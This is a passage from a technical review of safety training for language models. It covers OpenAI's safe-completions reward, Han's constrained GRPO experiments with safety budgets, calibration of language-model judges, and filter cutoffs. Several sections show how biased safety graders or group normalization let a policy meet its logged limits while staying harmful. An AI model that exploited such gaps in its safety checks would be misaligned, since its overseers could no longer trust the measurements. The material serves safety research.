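- **Helpfulness (h)** is high if the response helps either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives or a well-explained refusal that serves the user's underlying goals.

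The reward is r = h × s, where h is the helpfulness grade and s is the safety grade. A full answer that severely violates the policy earns 1 × 0 = 0. If a bare refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1, a refusal with good alternatives has 0.6, and both are fully safe, they earn 0.1 and 0.6. Without credit for indirect help, every response to a forbidden request would earn close to nothing, and training would hardly favor a refusal over a violation.

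OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior to judge responses by whether they would materially lower the barrier to harm. The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not targeted instructions. It defines the two ends of the safety scale, much as labels fix the zero in Safe RLHF. But Yuan and colleagues give no rule for when a minor violation should get 0.5 instead of 0.8, so the steps in between may be unequal, as on any ordinal scale.

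### Comparing the method with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Automated graders scored four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

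| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: safe, by people | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: more helpful, by people | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: safe, by people | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: more helpful, by people | 32% | 56% |
| o3 and GPT-5: moderate or high harm among unsafe biology responses, by a grader | 42.7% | 14.7% |

The controlled model's automated safety grades rose on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

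The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where the controlled model improved by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the rubric, under which a bare refusal gets a 1, safety advice gets a 2, and useful alternatives get a 3. A model can therefore gain two points without giving any of the requested information. But people also found the responses more helpful, so the gain is not just an artifact of the grader.

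The severity figures in the last row of the table cover only the unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risk, so they are not rates of harm across all responses. If 10% of a model's responses were unsafe, a share of 14.7% would mean that about 1.5% of all its responses carried moderate or high harm. People's ratings changed in the same direction as the grader's. The share of responses they called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

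The controlled experiment is good evidence for safe-completions as a whole, but it can't show how much multiplying the reward by the safety grade contributed, because the first training stage changed along with the reward.

Results from outside tests are more mixed. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. GPT-5.4 had the highest helpfulness score, 0.56, with unsafe responses counted as zero. Across all the models, however, high-level answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 19% for answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Leaving out the detailed steps may therefore not be enough to make an answer safe, yet high-level guidance is one of the three kinds of response that OpenAI's first training stage teaches.

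According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT gave more harmful responses than GPT-4o. The group concluded that safe-completions prevent harm less well than refusals did. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method, although OpenAI ran that experiment itself.

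### The spacing of the grades sets the trade-off

A response with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety grade of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, as does one with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety grade of 1. A fully helpful response with a minor violation therefore gets the same reward as a half-helpful response with none. Assigning different numbers to the safety grades can break this tie, even if the grades stay in the same order.

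| Safety grade used in the product | Reward for (1, 0.5) | Reward for (0.5, 1) | Favored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| s² | 0.25 | 0.50 | The safer one |
| s/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| (1 + s)/2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | The more helpful one |

The last row shows a lenient grader that finds half as much wrong with every response. Multiplying every safety grade by the same number, as in the third row, never changes which response gets the highest reward.

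Raising s to a power k has much the same effect as choosing a fixed weight. The logarithm of the reward is then log h + k log s, so k sets how much a proportional loss of safety counts relative to the same proportional loss of helpfulness. A plain product sets k = 1, which is also a choice of weight.

The bottom of the scale matters most. Some judges rarely give the extreme grades. GPT-5, for example, scored most of the worst clock drawings 1 out of 5 instead of 0. If a safety grader did the same, a severe violation would get a safety grade of 0.2, and a fully helpful but dangerous answer would get a reward of 0.2. That is more than the bare refusal's 0.1, but less than the reward for a refusal with good alternatives.

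### Why the product doesn't specify a rate of harm

A safety grade of 0 removes all of a response's reward but doesn't limit how often such responses occur. The earlier bold and cautious policies have helpfulness grades of 1 and 0.6. Suppose their costs, 0.4 and 0.1, are the shares of their answers that are severe violations, and all their other answers have a safety grade of 1.

The bold policy's average reward is 1 × 0.6 = 0.60, and the cautious policy's is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Training on the product therefore favors the bold policy for every prompt, even though 40% of its answers are severe violations. Squaring the safety grades makes no difference, because they are all 0 or 1.

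A small change in the *helpfulness* grades does change which policy training favors. If the grader gives the cautious answers 0.7 instead of 0.6, their average reward rises to 0.63 and training favors the cautious policy. The violation rate drops from 40% to 10%, although the safety grader is the same. With helpfulness as the reward and a violation budget of 20%, the violation rate is 20% under either grade.

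A real model has more than two options. It can learn to keep the useful part of an answer and drop the violation, which the product rewards. But whenever it can't tell exactly where the violation begins, the same arithmetic applies. If a fully safe answer has a helpfulness of 0.6, the product is higher on average for a complete answer as long as its chance of being a severe violation is below 40%.

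### The case for each

The safety grade multiplies the reward for each response separately, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones as they can in Safe RLHF's average. A severe violation earns no reward, and correcting it always adds reward. The method also has no Lagrange multiplier that can hit its cap, oscillate or fall to zero because the grader's average is wrong.

Multiplying has some theoretical support. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare a response that has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. The two responses tie when their usual raw reward scores are added. If the two judgments are independent, the chances of being good on both properties are 81% and about 45%, so multiplying favors the balanced response. In their experiments, adding log-probabilities,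 which ranks responses the same way as multiplying probabilities, gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than adding raw scores.

OpenAI's safety grade measures severity, though, so a 0.5 for a minor violation doesn't mean the response has a 50% chance of being safe. The logarithm's penalty also grows without limit as the grade approaches zero, whereas multiplying by the grade can only remove the reward the response would have earned. That difference explains the tolerance for a 40% risk.

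Another weakness of multiplying the grades is that the pressure to improve one depends on the other. Raising a response's safety grade from 0 to 1 adds exactly h, its helpfulness grade, to the reward. Helpful violations, which are often the most dangerous, therefore get the most pressure, but a clumsy answer that still contains something dangerous gets very little. *AP-GRPO* (2026), which trains a system to reconstruct impaired speech, avoids a product because of this dependence.

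A budget lets the developer set the intended rate of policy violations, and the algorithm finds the weight on the safety penalty. When the safety grade multiplies the reward, the developer learns the rate only after training and, if it is too high, has to change the grades or the data and train again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this kind of measurement as the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. The test prompts come from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that changes in graders and policies make scores from different system cards hard to compare.

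A budget works only if the grader's average is accurate, however. In *OpenSafeIntent*, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 grader's harm scores for dual-use prompts had a mean bias of −0.71 against people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 3. If the negative sign means that the grader scored harm lower than people did, as is usual, the grader was too lenient by almost a quarter of the scale. An error that large would make a 5% budget meaningless. It would also distort the product by raising a true safety grade of 0.5 to about 0.74, which would favor the more helpful response in the earlier tie.

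### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would use the same starting model, prompts, graders and training algorithm for every run. Some runs would train on the product, with several exponents for the safety grade. Others would train on helpfulness alone, with several budgets for harm. People would label the trained models' answers so that researchers could compare the methods' helpfulness at the same true rate of harm, and the severity of any remaining harm. Researchers should also record how many training runs each method needs to come within a percentage point of a requested harm rate, such as 2%, and whether it still does so with a more lenient grader.

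Nobody appears to have published such a test. Yuan and colleagues mention Safe RLHF as related work but compare their method only with refusal training. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, compares budgets against fixed weights and ordinary training, but not against multiplying the reward by a safety grade.

Other experiments compare products with sums. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that multiplying its two rewards worked better than adding them on one benchmark and about equally well on two others. In a smart-home task, *Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that replacing a product with a sum lowered accuracy by 4.62%. Neither experiment concerns safety or includes a budget.

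A developer could also combine the two methods by using h × s as the reward and setting a budget on the share of severe violations. In the example with the bold and cautious policies, a 20% budget would again give the mixture that uses the bold policy a third of the time. The Lagrange multiplier would be 0.06/0.3 = 0.2, compared with 1.33 when helpfulness alone is the reward, because multiplying by s already removes most of the bold policy's advantage.

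## Safety budgets for a vision-language model, with raw and calibrated scores

If a judge's average is wrong, a budget enforces the wrong rate. Most of the evidence for this so far has been arithmetic on scores of fixed outputs. Han's *Safety as a Budget* (November 2026) tested it in training runs. The policy was a small vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and a second model scored its responses to produce the costs.

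Han measured harm on attack prompts not in the training data. After ordinary training without a budget, 8.9% of the responses were harmful. Budgets of 10% each for harm and needless refusals lowered that only to 7.6%, partly because the second model overstated refusals. After Han corrected its scores with labeled examples, the same budgets lowered the share of harmful responses to 4.8%.

### One scorer with two jobs

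Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 120 harmful requests and 200 benign ones that look risky. For each response to a harmful request, the judge that supplies the costs, which Han calls the scorer, estimates p_h, the probability that the response gives real help. For each response to a benign request, it estimates p_r, the probability that the response refuses, and p_f, the probability that it is useful. The scorer doesn't classify the requests because the dataset already labels them as harmful or benign.

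The base reward is:

harmful prompt: 1 − p_h

benign prompt: 0.65 p_f + 0.35 (1 − p_r)

One budget caps the average p_h on harmful prompts at 0.10, and the other caps the average p_r on benign prompts at 0.10. Each budget has its own multiplier, λ_h for the first and λ_r for the second. The training code subtracts λ_h p_h from the reward on harmful prompts and λ_r p_r from the reward on benign ones. After every step, it adjusts each multiplier by half the gap between a running average of its cost and the budget, keeping the multiplier between 0 and 10.

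The scorer therefore does both of the jobs described earlier, ranking responses to the same prompt and supplying the averages for the budgets.

Han's main scorer was Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model with no training for this task. Han got probabilities from it using the method in *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026). The prompt gives a numbered list of the possible verdicts, and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each number as its answer. The method imitates Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for listed options instead of writing text. Han used Jev as a second scorer.

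Qwen3.5-4B's good calibration on a general benchmark did not carry over to Han's experiment. Li and Wagle found that the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by only 0.057 on average across the benchmark's 231 decisions. In Han's experiment, the model gave benign training responses an average refusal probability of 0.18, although the labeled refusal rate was 0.02.

### Where the multiplier comes to rest

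Han works out what such an error does to a multiplier. Let ε be the budget, h the true rate of harm or refusal, and m the scorer's mean bias, so that the measured rate is h + m. The multiplier stops moving in one of three states:

| Multiplier | Condition for it to stay there | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and the cap | h + m = ε | Exactly ε − m |
| At 0 | h + m ≤ ε | At most ε − m |
| At the cap | h + m ≥ ε | At least ε − m |

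Each state has a one-line proof. Between the limits, the multiplier stays constant only when the measured rate equals the budget. At 0 it cannot fall, so it stays there when the measured rate is below the budget. At the cap it cannot rise, so it stays there when the measured rate is above the budget. Subtracting m from both sides gives the last column. As the judge's error changed, the earlier bold and cautious policies passed through these same states.

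For refusals, ε − m is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. No policy can have a negative refusal rate, so the multiplier should climb to its cap of 10. The measured rate of 0.18 is 0.08 above the budget, which adds 0.04 to the multiplier per step. At that pace, it would reach 3.2 over the 80 steps of training and would need about 250 steps to reach the cap. In Han's run, the multiplier reached 2.8, although the policy refused only 2% of benign test prompts.

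A penalty for refusals pushes the model toward answering even when those refusals aren't happening, and some of that effect carries over to harmful requests.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives the unbiased version of the first state for agents that must limit their spending. It shows that if the multiplier is positive and below its cap at the solution, the overspending rate equals its target.

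Han's result gives the values at which a multiplier can settle, but doesn't prove that training reaches them. The bias m can also change as the policy changes. In one run, the refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, but the harm bias was −0.24 early on and averaged −0.02 overall. A developer who saw only the average would think the harm scores needed no correction.

### Fitting an isotonic map

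Han corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function that fits a set of labels most closely. Suppose a scorer gives five responses the harm probabilities in the first row, and a judge labels each response harmful (1) or harmless (0).

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
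| Mapped score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |

The labels for C and D are in the wrong order, since the response with the lower score is the harmful one. The method replaces both labels with their average, 0.5, and leaves the other labels unchanged. The mapped scores never decrease as the raw scores rise, and their average equals the average label, so the map removes the mean bias on the examples used to fit it. Five examples are far too few in practice. Han found that 200 labels per question reduced the scorer's bias to about 0.01.

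The map also ties C with D, as it does A with B. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a similar correction removed the average gap between model and expert ratings but narrowed the range of scores, which it attributes to raising the judges' strict scores while the maximum stayed at 5. Narrowing the range does no harm to an average, but a training algorithm that compares responses gets no signal from two with the same score.

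Han therefore used the mapped scores only in the penalties and budget checks, and kept the raw scores in the base reward. With Jev as the scorer, 5.7% of test responses were harmful this way, compared with 7.0% when the base reward also used mapped scores. With Qwen3.5-4B and a smooth S-shaped map, the figures were 7.6% and 8.7%. A smooth map creates no exact ties, so if the Qwen difference is real, ties can't be the whole explanation. Han reports a significant result for the two comparisons combined, but not for the Qwen comparison alone.

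A smooth map may also be safer when a judge uses only a few distinct scores. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted its calibration examples in that case, and recommends smoother curves with fewer adjustable parameters.

Because the bias changes during training, Han fitted the map to responses from a complete earlier run without a budget, not just to the starting model's responses. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) show in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that a map fitted to one policy's answers can fail on another's. Their map worked for three of the four other policies they tested, but overstated the average quality of the fourth, a deliberately unhelpful policy, by 0.31. Their remedy is to label a small sample from each new policy and check whether the average error is still zero.

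### Changing the level but not the order

The refusal result fits the theory, but the raw and mapped scores differ in more than their average. For a cleaner test, Han raised all of Jev's probabilities to the same power, which preserves their order. With a power of 0.3, a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.41. With a power of 3, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.125. Han used the changed probabilities only for the penalties and budget checks, and kept the original ones for the base reward.

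The third column below shows ε − m, calculated from the average scores and labels that Han reports. The values are approximate because m changes during training.

| Probabilities in the penalty and budget check | Average harm score | Budget minus bias | Final multipliers, harm and refusal | Harmful test responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to the power 0.3 | 0.46 | −0.17 | 10.0 and 10.0 | 7.1% |
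| Isotonic map | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.84 and 0.00 | 5.8% |
| Unchanged | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.42 and 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Raised to the power 3 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 12.2% |

(The last column averages three training runs with different random seeds. The multipliers come from one of them.)

Each distortion produced the predicted state in all three runs. With the inflated scores, both multipliers rose to the cap. If every response had the same probability, it would have to be below 0.0005 before inflation to meet a budget of 0.10 afterward. With the deflated scores, the harm multiplier peaked below 0.6, fell to zero and stayed there. The policy met the limit according to the log, but it was no safer than one trained without a budget.

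Inflating the scores did not make the policy especially dangerous or safe. The refusal multiplier was also at 10, so the two penalties probably counteracted each other. The result depended on the cap of 10, which Han had chosen for other reasons, and no longer on the budget of 0.10.

The isotonic map gave the lowest harm, but some of the drop from 7.5% to 5.8% comes from a lower effective limit. On labeled responses that Han had kept out of the fitting, the average mapped score was 0.25 and the true rate was 0.21. The map had replaced a small underestimate with a small overestimate, which made the budget stricter.

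### How group normalization cancels the multiplier

Even with accurate scores, the budget did nothing under the standard version of the training algorithm. Han used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, here four. The algorithm compares each response's reward r_i with the rest of its group to get an advantage:

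A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Because GRPO compares responses within the group, it doesn't need a second network to predict how good a response to each prompt should be.

On a harmful prompt, the reward minus the penalty is 1 − p_h − λ_h p_h = 1 − (1 + λ_h) p_h. The multiplier λ_h scales both the differences between responses and the standard deviation by 1 + λ_h, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor.

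| p_h | Reward when λ_h = 0 | Reward when λ_h = 4 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.60 |

Normalization gives every group advantages of the same typical size, so a larger multiplier can't make harmful prompts count for more relative to benign ones, as it should. When the penalty uses mapped scores, the multiplier doesn't cancel exactly, because those scores don't rise in proportion to p_h, but the overall size of the advantages is still fixed. In Han's runs with calibrated scores and standard GRPO, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the policy did not become safer. On average, 10.2% of its test responses were harmful, against 8.9% without a budget.

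Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's did not solve the problem, because a larger λ_h then increases the whole batch's standard deviation. This shrinks the advantages on benign prompts instead of increasing those on harmful ones. In one run each, harm was 8.3% without a budget, 7.7% with raw scores and 7.5% with calibrated scores, but the differences were not significant.

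The simplest repair is to omit the division, so that the multiplier has the effect the Lagrangian prescribes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this for another reason, that the division gives some questions more weight than others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight for rewards of 0 or 1 as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's chance of success on the question. A question the policy gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as one it gets right half the time.

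Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, keep the division but apply it to the reward and each cost separately:

A_i = λ_R z(R_i) − λ_1 z(C_1i) − λ_2 z(C_2i) − …

Here z(·) subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and λ_R is the weight on the reward. In their version the weights add up to 1, so raising the weight on one cost leaves less for the reward and the other costs. Han used the same separate normalization but kept the weight on the reward at 1.

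Their analysis covers the more general case in which the reward and the cost measure different things. The multiplier then doesn't cancel completely, but its effect is distorted. Suppose that within a group the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, the cost has one of 0.4, and the two are uncorrelated. If training normalizes their combination, the formula that Girgis and colleagues derive gives these effective weights:

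| Multiplier on cost | Reward and cost, normalized together | Reward and cost, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 and 0.97 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 and 0.99 | 1 and 2 |

With joint normalization, doubling the multiplier hardly changes the weight on cost but halves the weight on reward. The cost also starts with four times the reward's influence, only because it varies more.

Separate normalization also pushes the policy away from a rare violation more strongly than from a common one. If one response in a group of 16 is a violation, its normalized cost is 3.9, but if eight are violations, each has a normalized cost of 1.0. This may be welcome in a safety system, but, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, it means that training no longer solves the original constrained problem exactly.

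### What calibration changed

The next table shows the share of test responses that were harmful, averaged over three runs with Qwen3.5-4B as the scorer. The test had 1,037 attack prompts from four collections, with the harmful intent in the text, the image or the combination of the two.

| Normalization | No budget | Budgets, raw scores | Budgets, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and penalty together | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
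| None | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Reward and penalty separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

(With no penalty, the first and third rows are the same method.)

Both repairs were necessary. Calibration did not help when normalization removed the multiplier's effect, and raw scores gave only a small improvement with either of the other methods. With separate normalization and calibrated scores, harm was lower than under standard GRPO in every run and on all four collections. The 95% interval for the reduction was 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points.

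The calibrated budget reduced harm more in training without normalization (7.0 points versus 4.1) because that training started from a worse baseline. Training without normalization also moved the policy only about half as far from the starting model as separate normalization did.

Could a developer get the same result by fixing the refusal budget by hand? Han tried several ways in single runs without normalization.

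| Change to the raw budgets | Harmful test responses |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7% |
| Fix the harm weight at 2, with no refusal penalty | 9.7% |
| Raise the refusal budget from 0.10 to 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Remove the refusal budget | 9.0% |
| Calibrate harm scores only | 8.7% |
| Calibrate refusal scores only | 8.1% |
| Calibrate both | 7.1% |

In theory, raising the refusal budget by the bias of 0.16 is the right correction for a constant offset, and it helped a lot. Over three runs, removing the refusal budget altogether lowered harm from 11.9% to 9.1%, nearly half of the improvement from calibration. The rest depends on correcting the harm scores, which underestimate harm early on in a way that no single adjustment to the budget would fix.

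Harm fell by about half, from 10.1% to 5.1%, on attacks that put the request in the picture, such as an image of a forbidden activity with a caption asking for the steps to perform it. On HADES, a separate collection of image attacks, it fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. The scorer receives only text, but a response that complies often names what is in the picture. In one run, 32 of 59 harmful responses to such attacks named the pictured activity in their first sentences.

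The safer policy refused on average 4.0% of 100 benign prompts chosen to look risky, up from 1.3% under standard GRPO but well below the 10% budget. The figure of at most 2% in Han's summary pools these prompts with 300 others that the policies almost never refused. A written instruction to decline harmful requests lowered the untrained model's harm to 5.0%, but made it refuse 25% of the 100 risky-looking prompts.

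### Budgets of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05

A budget is useful only if changing it changes the policy. Han tested three harm budgets with Jev's raw scores, along with two fixed weights.

| Harm control | Final multiplier | Measured harm at the end of training | Harmful test responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 0 | 0.23 | 12.2% |
| Budget 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 12.0% |
| Budget 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.12 | 7.6% |
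| Budget 0.05 | 3.78 | 0.09 | 6.5% |
| Fixed weight 1.42 | 1.42 | Not reported | 12.0% |
| Fixed weight 2 | 2 | 0.09 | 8.1% |

Tightening the budget lowered the harm rate, but not in proportion. Going from 0.20 to 0.10 cut the rate by 4.4 percentage points, and going from 0.10 to 0.05 cut it by only 1.1. After 80 steps, the model still had not met the tightest budget. Its measured rate was 0.09, and the multiplier was still rising. Han reports that it settled in a run of 120 steps.

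Under the loosest budget, the multiplier rose at first but was back at zero by step 53. After that, training continued as if there were no budget.

All the rows come from one random seed. The gap between the budgets of 0.10 and 0.05 is about 11 responses out of 1,025, and the result for a budget of 0.10 varied much more than that between seeds. Harm fell from 12.2% to 7.6% with the first seed, from 10.8% to 5.1% with the second, and only from 10.0% to 9.8% with the third.

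Han suggests that the multiplier rose slowly at first in the third run because Jev's early estimate of harm was only 0.20, compared with 0.26 and 0.36 in the others, and links the result to this slow start. The explanation is plausible but rests on three runs. Calibration seems to have helped most where the raw budget failed. Han's averages imply that harm in the third run was about 6.5% with the isotonic map.

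Han's run with the weight fixed at 1.42, where the multiplier settles, gave 12.0% harm, no better than with no budget. This is surprising, because that weight should give much the same policy as the budget. A fixed weight of 2, the multiplier's peak during training, gave 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the budget's 7.6%. In so short a run, the weight early in training seems to matter more than its final value. But each weight had only one run, and a four-point difference is within the range that different seeds produced.

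The better weight also did not transfer. With Jev, a weight of 2 worked about as well as the budget, but with Qwen3.5-4B it gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the calibrated budget. Han found the weight of 2 only by running the budget first.

A budget of 10% applies to measured harm on the training prompts and does not mean that users will experience 10% harm. Han selected those prompts because the starting model answered them harmfully in some attempts and safely in others, so they are not typical of the test prompts or of ordinary use.

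The calibrated runs may not have settled either. In one of them, the judge labeled every training response, and from step 20 on the calibrated estimates stayed within 3 percentage points of the labeled rates, which is good evidence that the calibration map remained accurate as the policy changed. But the labeled harm rate averaged 3.2% over the last 20 steps, so the calibrated estimate averaged at most about 6.2%, well under the budget. The multiplier must therefore still have been falling, by at least 0.019 per step on average. With more training, harm could have risen back toward 10%.

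### Checking the judge's labels

Qwen3.8-Max, a language-model judge, helped select the training prompts, supplied the labels for fitting the maps, and decided which test responses were harmful. If it misses some kind of harm, the maps carry that error into the budget, and the test counts the policy's harmful responses of that kind as harmless.

Han repeated the calibration with labels from Llama-3.3-70B. With these labels, harm averaged 6.6% over three runs without normalization, compared with 6.1% with the original labels, a difference that could easily be chance. The benefit of calibration therefore doesn't depend on using the test judge's own labels.

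Qwen3-VL-Plus, a different test judge that was given the images as well as the text, was much stricter than the original judge but ranked the three training setups in the same order. In single runs without normalization, it rated 23.2% of responses harmful without a budget, 20.8% with raw budgets and 12.6% with calibrated ones, compared with 13.3%, 12.7% and 7.1% for the original judge. Calibration clearly helped by both measures, but the calibrated model would meet a limit of 10% harmful responses on the test prompts only under the original judge.

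One person also labeled 200 responses without seeing either judge's verdict. These labels agreed closely with the original judge's (Cohen's κ of 0.85) and less closely with the image-reading judge's (0.71). When the sample is weighted to represent all the responses, the person's labels mark 11.2% as harmful and the original judge's mark 9.9%. Even a map fitted perfectly to the original judge would therefore understate the harmful share by about 1.3 percentage points, measured against the person's labels.

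Han used the person's labels to estimate harm for every model, and the estimate was again lower with calibrated budgets, at 8.2% compared with 13.6% for raw budgets. These estimates depend on the judges making the same kinds of errors on every model's responses, which Han couldn't check for each model with only 200 labels spread over many models. A second annotator would have shown how much people disagree about these responses.

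The policy has 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use. Han ran one test with an 8-billion-parameter policy that already met the budget. The calibrated budget correctly stayed inactive, while the raw one raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. A false refusal penalty can therefore make a fairly safe model worse. The test doesn't show whether calibration can make a larger model safer when that model starts above its budget.

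### Constrained GRPO with costs of 0 and 1

Girgis and colleagues tested separate normalization on tasks where software can check the rules, so judge error doesn't affect the results. They used indicator costs, so each budget limits a violation rate. Han used probabilities instead, so a response could receive a partial penalty.

In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting how often it stepped on lava and how often it let its battery run low, each to a rate of 1%. With joint normalization, training drove both violation rates almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalization, the rates rose toward their limits, and the agent used this allowance to reach the goal more reliably. Training was also more consistent across five seeds.

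In the next task, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned a car's route in a driving simulator. The budgets allowed the car to cause a collision in up to 1% of scenes, leave the drivable area in up to 1%, and drive in the wrong direction in up to 1%. The overall score multiplies pass-or-fail safety grades by an average of grades for progress, comfort and similar qualities.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
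|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Budgets, normalized together | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Budgets, normalized separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Budgets with PPO | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

(The two percentage columns are for real scenes. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards and costs.)

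Separate normalization did better than joint normalization in both kinds of scene, though PPO was ahead on the synthetic ones. No method met the 1% limits on the test scenes, where the lowest rate of drivable-area violations was 7.2%.

The second row is also relevant to OpenAI's choice to multiply the reward by a safety grade. Training directly on a product lowered the driving model's product score. Girgis and colleagues suggest that a single violation reduces the reward to zero, so the model gets no credit for fixing one problem while another remains. Budgets keep a separate signal for each rule. The comparison uses driving rules with exact grades, so it is only indirect evidence about chat models and graded judgments of harm.

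In a third experiment, language models of three sizes solved grade-school math problems. The reward favored short solutions, and a budget limited the share of wrong answers.

| Model size | Required share correct | Correct in the test, normalized together | Correct in the test, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

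Girgis and colleagues report that the models met every requirement on the training problems, but all fell short on new ones. The 3-billion-parameter model was allowed 10% wrong answers and gave 19.8% in the test. No judge was involved, so a judge's skewed average can't explain the misses. A budget can miss its target simply because new prompts are harder for the model than its training prompts.

They also warn that one impossible constraint can stall progress on the others. Han's refusal budget was an example of this. It was easy to meet, but the scorer's bias made it look impossible.

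*CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines indicator costs with labels from a language-model judge. The model answers questions from an image and a text that may contradict each other, and it should decline when neither supports an answer. One budget limits unsupported answers and another limits needless refusals. When the multipliers changed during training, the model gave unsupported answers in 7.3% of conflicting cases, compared with 19.6% for one pair of fixed penalties.

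Jiang and colleagues subtract the penalties before normalizing, the order that caused trouble for Han. But they compare only two attempts at a time, so normalization always gives the better attempt the same positive advantage and the worse one the same negative advantage. The multiplier can still change which attempt is better. In Han's experiment, it couldn't change the ranking on harmful prompts with raw scores, because the reward and the penalty both ranked responses by p_h.

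*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate normalization to a robot arm that must move objects without hitting obstacles. A network estimates the chance of contact at each step, and the cost is the average estimate over the 16 riskiest steps of each attempt, with a budget of 0.2. The trained arm completed 53.3% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for the best competing method.

At the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, but about 27% of attempts in simulated tests at the same difficulty included a collision. The predicted cost is averaged over the riskiest steps, so it does not measure the collision rate. *SafeDojo* warns that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not establish that the robot meets the real safety constraint.

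## Choosing cutoffs and correcting rates with labelled examples

Constrained training can end with a policy whose real violation rate is well above its budget, as with the robot arm in *SafeDojo*. Without more training, a developer can still block individual answers whose scores exceed a cutoff. The developer can also have people label a sample of answers, measure the judge's errors on them, and correct the violation rate estimated from its ratings.

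### How MultiRisk sets several cutoffs

In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass each answer through a series of filters in a fixed order of priority. Each filter compares one score, such as a judge's probability of violent content, with a cutoff. If the answer passes every filter, the user receives it. Otherwise, the first filter it fails determines what happens, such as a refusal or an added warning.

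Every such intervention has a cost V, and every filter j has a budget β:

E[Vⱼ × 1(the answer passes filters 1 to j − 1 and fails filter j)] ≤ βⱼ

The expression 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. These budgets limit the cost of intervening but don't limit the harm that gets through. With a cost of 1 per refusal and a budget of 0.05, a filter refuses about 5% of answers. If 20% of answers are harmful, at least 15% of answers are harmful ones that still reach users. If none are harmful, the filter still refuses about 5%.

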